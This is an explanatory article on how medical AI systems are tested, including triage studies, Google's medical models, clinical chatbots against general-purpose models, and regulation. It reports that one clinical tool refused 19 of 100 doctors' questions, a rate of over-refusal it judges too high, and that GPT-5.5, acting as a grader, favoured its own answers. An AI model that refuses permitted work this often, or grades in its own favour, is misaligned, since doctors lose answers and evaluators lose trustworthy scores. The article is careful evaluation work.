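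Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined the study's released data and found that the 51.6% represents 33 of 64 responses, not a share of all 960. The 64 responses were all to versions of four scenarios, two about worsening asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. ChatGPT Health sent patients with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction or meningitis to the emergency room, but the answer key apparently allowed more than one level of urgency for those cases, which excluded them from the calculation. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT Health often underestimated the urgency of two illnesses, not that it misses half of all emergencies.

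OpenAI objected to the study for another reason. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that it was "a misleading reflection" of the tool's performance "in real-world scenarios". In a fuller reply, quoted in eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said that people are meant to have a conversation with the tool and answer its follow-up questions. Mount Sinai's prompt ruled this out by telling the model to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no clarifying questions.

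Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested whether the answer format mattered, using six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In an early experiment with their own asthma scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care, the correct answer, in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

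With Mount Sinai's own four emergency scenarios, free answers looked worse:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated less urgent than an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Much of the 50% comes from the scoring. The four-level scale has nothing between seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours and going to the emergency department now. All the free-form answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care, and the graders put them in the lower category. Many free-form answers also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, which is reasonable advice but hard to score from a single message.

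This supports OpenAI's complaint that the format affects the result, but not the implication that a more natural format would show the models to be safer. Mount Sinai's researchers argue that a tool that fails with clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with what patients type, and the Oxford experiment's results are consistent with that. But a model that asks good questions could recover facts that a single message leaves out. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not resolve this question, because ChatGPT Health was unavailable to them in Australia and their own tests also ended after one reply.

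## Who does the testing: developers' reports and outside checks

Outsiders have much less to work with when checking results about Google's medical models than the Australian researchers had when they re-examined the ChatGPT Health study. Those researchers could not use the product, but they could analyse the original team's data and dispute its conclusions. Google or its parent company, Alphabet, paid for every study in this table.

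| Study | Who designed and wrote it | Who else took part | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM, 2023 | Mostly Google staff | Clinicians and lay people who wrote or graded answers | Question sets are public, the model is not |
| Med-PaLM 2, 2023 to 2025 | 32 Google authors, 3 from Stanford | Physicians who wrote or graded answers | No, and Google has withdrawn the product based on it |
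| Med-Gemini, two papers, 2024 | Mostly Google staff | Physicians and radiologists who graded outputs | Some image sets are public, the models are not |
| AMIE with actors, by text and video, 2024 to 2026 | Mostly Google staff | Doctors, actors and specialist graders | No, though one journal referee tried a version |
| AMIE in the Boston clinic, 2026 | About two-thirds Google, the rest mostly hospital staff | The hospital recruited patients, supervised chats and supplied graders | Partly: the Gemini models underneath are on sale, but the prompts and code are secret |

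The Boston study is the easiest to imitate because that version of AMIE had no medical fine-tuning. Brodeur and colleagues describe its five conversation phases, from intake to wrap-up, so an outside team could write its own prompts for them and run them on Gemini. But the team would be testing an imitation of AMIE, and a different result might only be due to worse prompts.

Google withheld the original prompts and code mainly because of the safety implications of unmonitored medical use, and partly because they depend on its internal software. The safety argument was stronger for Med-PaLM, which nobody could otherwise get. Anyone can already ask Gemini a medical question, so it is less clear what danger releasing the prompts would add.

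### What a closed model prevents

Google's researchers met the same obstacle with a competitor's model. In the Med-PaLM 2 paper, Singhal and colleagues warned that comparisons with GPT-4 "are not straightforward because it is a proprietary system". They had searched their own model's training data for the test questions but couldn't search GPT-4's, just as OpenAI's researchers could not have searched Med-PaLM 2's.

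Singhal and colleagues recommend this kind of search over probing a model from the outside for memorised questions, which they consider inconclusive. Outsiders can only probe, for example by asking a model to reconstruct a question from its answer options.

Closed models also change or disappear. MedLM lasted less than two years, so a hospital that had tested it in 2024 would now have results for a product it can't use. Google switched AMIE from one Gemini model to another halfway through the Boston study and disclosed the change. But a company can update a commercial product without telling anyone, and a tester who then gets a different score can't tell whether the first test was wrong or the model has changed.

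Developers also choose the prompts and the models they compare against. The Med-PaLM 2 paper compares the model with OpenAI's GPT-4-base on nine sets of exam questions and gives two columns of scores for Med-PaLM 2. One column uses the same model and prompting method throughout. The other gives the best score from any prompting method and, for MedQA, from the variant tuned on exam questions alone.

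| Med-PaLM 2 scores used | Sets where it leads GPT-4-base | Ties | Sets where it trails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and method throughout | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Best score for each set | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Many of these gaps are small enough to be chance, so neither row shows which model had more medical knowledge. But the choice of column determines whether Med-PaLM 2 mostly trails GPT-4-base or is about level with it. GPT-4-base got one prompt with five worked examples, while Med-PaLM 2 generated 44 responses to each question for the first column. With more elaborate prompting, GPT-4 scored higher than both on MedQA. To Google's credit, it published both columns, so readers can do this count themselves.

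### The case for developers' studies

Most of this evidence would not exist without the developers. Only Google could have searched PaLM 2's training data, and few universities could have paid for 300 video consultations with professional actors or for a doctor to watch 100 patient chats in full.

Some company research is also done carefully. The Boston team registered its study on ClinicalTrials.gov and decided beforehand to stop at 100 completed chats or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first, so it couldn't end recruitment when the results looked favorable. The main Med-PaLM and AMIE papers went through peer review at *Nature*, *Nature Medicine* and *The Lancet*. Referees can seldom run the model, but those who reviewed AMIE's disease-management study caught an implausible P value and questioned how well the human doctors had performed.

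Google's papers also contain results unfavorable to its own systems. Singhal and colleagues reported that Med-PaLM's answers contained incorrect or inappropriate material far more often than clinicians' answers did. Brodeur and colleagues stated in their abstract that the clinic's doctors wrote more practical and more cost-effective plans than AMIE. Diaz reported safety gaps in Google's health agent based on harm ratings from Google's own study.

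Developers' summaries can emphasize favorable results. The abstract of the Med-PaLM 2 paper says that physicians preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria but doesn't name the ninth, which was inaccurate or irrelevant content. Company announcements go further. Palepu (2026), in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, called the video study the first of its kind, and Schaekermann's headline for the Boston results emphasized better relationships between patients and physicians. Live Well News, by contrast, mentioned the lack of a comparison group and Alphabet's funding in its article summary. Readers can correct for this kind of emphasis by reading the full papers, but they can't correct for studies that a company never ran or never published.

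### General-purpose models against clinical tools

The most discussed independent test of medical AI in 2026 evaluated OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial chatbots for doctors, rather than Google's models. Neither chatbot's maker has published its base model or training methods. Such tools typically use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches guidelines, journal articles and expert summaries for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

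Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues there and at the University of Texas at Austin asked whether this makes the answers better. They compared the two tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026. The study had three parts:

1. The systems answered 500 MedQA questions.
2. They responded to 500 items from OpenAI's HealthBench.
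3. They answered 100 real questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve US clinicians graded these answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

The researchers included Google's AI-generated search summaries in the third part because doctors see them very often. Three clinicians graded each answer, for a total of 1,800 gradings across six systems. Dennstädt reports the scores in *Medicine*.

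| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google search summaries | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general-purpose models did better than the clinical tools on all three tests. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, they also did better on most of the individual questions from doctors, so a few bad answers don't explain the gap. The researchers concluded that the clinical tools are probably safe for routine use but no better than the leading general models.

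The three parts aren't equally strong evidence. On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500, a gap that could easily be luck, and the general models may have seen many of the questions in training. The HealthBench gap is much larger, but a panel of three AI models scored those answers. OpenAI reported a score of 58.4 on the full benchmark for its newer GPT-5.5, so the scoring or the selection of items must have differed, and the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

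The real doctors' questions are the best of the three because they were never public. The lowest-scoring general model and OpenEvidence were 0.28 points apart on a scale that spans three points. The clinicians' safety ratings didn't differ significantly between systems, but in their comments they often noted safety-relevant omissions in the OpenEvidence answers and the Google summaries.

UpToDate Expert AI declined to answer 19 of the 100 questions, compared with one to three for the general models. How this affected its average depends on how the graders marked refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark, its other 81 answers averaged about 3.68 ((317 − 19)/81), which is higher than Gemini's score. If the average excludes refusals, its answers were the weakest of the six. A doctor might reasonably prefer a tool that declines questions its sources don't cover, but not if it declines one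 question in five.

### The vendors' replies

OpenEvidence called for the journal to retract the paper. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the company's claim that the authors had a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". According to the company, the NYU team had asked for an API (an interface that lets software send questions automatically) to use OpenEvidence in a competing in-house product, and the paper came after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its relevant interests as the hospital and journal require.

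The public record doesn't show what happened between them. The team's advice deserves some scepticism because it suggests that hospitals develop their own models on their own data, which OpenEvidence says NYU was already doing. But an interest in the outcome doesn't explain why twelve blinded clinicians preferred the general models' answers.

OpenEvidence's criticisms of the benchmarks are stronger. Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that the company gave an example of a HealthBench item on which it scored 20% lower for leaving out a particular email header. The journal's peer reviewers had similar doubts. The first submission used only MedQA and HealthBench, and one reviewer objected to the "epistemic circularity" of tests whose design and scoring share a lineage with the models they rank. The authors then added the questions from real doctors. But OpenEvidence had relied on the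 same kind of test a year earlier, when it advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam.

In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, says that AI graders "tend to reward family resemblance". UpToDate also complained that nobody could reproduce the study, because its authors released the grading rubric but only some of the 100 questions. The complaint is fair, but the company itself doesn't let researchers run automated tests on its product.

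That lack of access may have affected the results. The NYU team had to type 1,100 questions by hand into each of the two clinical tools, while researchers can usually send questions to the general models by software. A later study tested several clinical tools both ways, and every one scored lower when the questions were entered by hand. That study ran its two rounds at different times, so product updates may explain some of the difference, but the NYU scores could understate what the clinical tools can do.

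### Two studies with the opposite result

Three days after the paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers, who posted a preprint less than two weeks later. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers and chose the better one on five criteria or called them equal.

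The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The score runs from −100%, for a system that always loses, to 100%. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking. Its lead was clear but not overwhelming. Against GPT-5.5, the weakest competitor, it won on accuracy in 45.0% of comparisons and lost in 14.7%, and the physicians saw no difference in the other 40%.

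OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. About half of those 149 had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders gave OpenEvidence a lead of 33.8% on accuracy and the others gave it a lead of 22.6%, so familiarity with the product can't explain the whole result.

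Agreement between the physicians was modest. Feng and colleagues report that two physicians judging the same pair of answers agreed about 75% of the time, but they counted ratings within one step of each other on the five-step scale as agreement. Random ratings would agree 52% of the time by that rule.

In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. NYU's doctors had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and the doctors in the later study had chosen OpenEvidence, which the company has tuned to its users' needs. Oermann suggested to Palmer that the results differed because NYU's questions were short and the later study's were far longer. The random sample of 20 questions that Feng and colleagues published doesn't support this, because each is a single sentence, such as what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a mass.

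The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, because both teams also used HealthBench. On those questions, OpenEvidence trailed the general models by at least 14 points in the NYU study, yet had a positive win difference of 14.1% on accuracy in the later one. The model versions differed, and only Feng and colleagues used OpenEvidence's API. The biggest difference was probably the grading. AI models scored the answers against OpenAI's criteria in the NYU study, while physicians compared them directly in the later one.

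Feng and colleagues also had three AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. The correlation between its ranking of the four systems and the physicians' ranking was −0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This supports Bonis's point about family resemblance. But the AI graders generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, so a biased grader doesn't necessarily pick the wrong one.

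The third comparison is the most informative. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a safety test from 100 consultations in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular test, by how much each would help or harm the patient. An answer can lose marks for recommending something harmful or for leaving out something necessary. Critics of AI triage cite a 22.2% rate of potential severe harm, which comes from earlier results on this test.

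At first the researchers had no API access to the best-known clinical tools. The makers of OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health gave them access after they published sample cases and their scoring code. The results don't include UpToDate Expert AI. In the July 2026 update, the four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

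Most of the severe errors were omissions, which a search through guidelines may help prevent. A prompt that encouraged complete answers improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, but the clinical tools still performed better under every prompt the team tried.

Wu and colleagues also tested for memorisation without seeing the models' training data, which developers keep secret. They published some of the cases and kept the rest private, so a model that had memorised the public cases should do much better on those. To test this method, they deliberately exposed two models to the public cases, and both then scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the systems they were evaluating showed this pattern. The check needs no cooperation from the developer, and any medical benchmark could include it.

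The companies still advertised the results. Doximity promoted its ranking above OpenEvidence, although the differences between the clinical tools were not significant. OpenEvidence said it was the most popular AI tool in a part of the study where doctors could use whatever they liked.

The field is so small that independence is also a matter of degree. Karan Singhal, the first author of both Med-PaLM papers, is the last author of OpenAI's HealthBench paper. Jonathan Chen of Stanford is a co-author of the Med-PaLM 2 paper and a senior author of the NOHARM study. Adam Rodman, a leader of the Boston study of AMIE, is also a senior author of the NOHARM study, and Spichak quotes him as an outside expert on the NYU paper. These overlaps aren't improper, and few other people have the experience. In practice, an independent study is one that the maker of the product didn't pay for or run. By that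 standard, the NYU and NOHARM studies are independent, and the study by Feng and colleagues is only partly independent.

None of the three studies tested Med-PaLM 2, Med-Gemini or AMIE, and they provide little evidence on whether medical fine-tuning works, because nobody outside the companies knows how much fine-tuning the clinical tools have had. They show that a medical label is a poor guide to quality, since the same product can lose to general models on one set of questions and beat them on another. A hospital choosing between tools would therefore learn more from a blinded test on a few hundred of its own doctors' questions than from any of the published rankings. The NOHARM results also suggest that connecting a model to good medical sources may matter more than training it on medicine, which fits with Google's recent work on AMIE.

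### The hospital pilots nobody reported

Hospitals began trying Med-PaLM 2 long before the full paper came out. Google gave selected customers access in April 2023. The Mayo Clinic was among the early testers, and HCA Healthcare, one of the largest US hospital companies, also tried it that year. The Daily Beast's *Medical AI Chatbots Need Standards—but Not From Google* was among the articles that questioned the arrangement.

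In August 2023, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to ask for more openness about the pilots of Med-PaLM 2. He asked how accurate the model was, which hospitals were using it, whether patients knew and what happened to their data. Google told the press that a select group of organisations was doing limited testing, that these customers kept control of their data and that Med-PaLM 2 was not a chatbot. It answered part of his question about data, but not his questions about accuracy or whether patients knew.

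Neither hospital group appears to have published results from its pilot. Even a short report could have given the number of notes or answers the model produced, the share staff had to correct and the number of errors that reached a patient's record. The Med-PaLM 2 paper appeared after Google had turned the model into a product and sold it to hospitals, but it says that validating such assistance in real workflows "remains an important area of future work".

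The pilots may have gone well, or they may have produced mistakes like the "basilar ganglia" in Google's Med-Gemini paper, which a neurologist could point out only because Google had published the paper. Companies and hospitals have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the lack of any report is a weak sign that the results were not impressive. It could equally mean that nobody had collected data worth publishing.

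### Reporting rules

Researchers who do publish now have checklists to follow. The main one for language models is TRIPOD-LLM, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 and extends an older guideline for studies of medical prediction models. Its 19 main items cover matters such as the model and its version, the data, the prompts, the people who judged the outputs and the funding. Related guidelines cover early tests in live care (DECIDE-AI), randomised trials of AI (CONSORT-AI) and studies of chatbots that give health advice (CHART).

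Brodeur and colleagues followed TRIPOD-LLM and included the completed checklist with their study of AMIE in Boston. Outsiders still can't rerun that study exactly, because the guideline allows a team to describe its methods and explain why it won't share the code. The checklists make it easier to find a study's weaknesses, such as a change of model halfway through, but they don't set a minimum standard of performance or apply to pilots whose owners publish nothing.

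### What regulators ask for

Regulators can demand evidence before a product goes on sale, but US law exempts many tools for doctors. Under a 2016 law, software is not a medical device, and so needs no review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it supports health professionals rather than patients, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation. A chatbot for doctors that cites its sources can plausibly meet these conditions. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation further, allowing such software in some cases to offer a single recommendation instead of a list of options.

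Palmer reports that the FDA doesn't regulate the clinical chatbots, although hundreds of thousands of US doctors use them. Their makers therefore don't have to show the FDA any evidence that the answers are accurate. Daniel Nadler, the head of OpenEvidence, told Palmer that questions about safety need "FDA-grade research", and suggested comparing death rates, readmissions and medical errors between health systems that had adopted different tools. He said OpenEvidence would grant researchers API access case by case, but not for multiple-choice tests or other tests that some models have obviously memorised. Avoiding memorised tests is sensible, but a company that chooses its testers can also turn away those it expects to be critical.

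The exemption would probably not cover Google's research systems if Google tried to sell them. AMIE gives possible diagnoses to patients, and Med-Gemini reads X-rays and CT scans. Both would probably need FDA authorisation, though not necessarily a clinical trial. Most devices get to market after the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For image-reading software, this often means a test on stored scans.

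The European Union has no comparable exemption for software that advises on individual patients. Its Medical Device Regulation treats software as a device if the maker intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, and usually requires an outside body to check it before sale. The maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, collecting evidence that the software performs as claimed, and keep it up to date. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in such devices, including stating the system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

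In both places, the rules depend heavily on what the maker says the product is for. A company can keep a general-purpose chatbot outside the device rules by stating that it isn't meant for diagnosis, even if millions of people use it for that. The EU requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and the highest-risk devices, so a medical chatbot in a lower class could pass its evaluation there without patients, doctors or independent researchers seeing the results.
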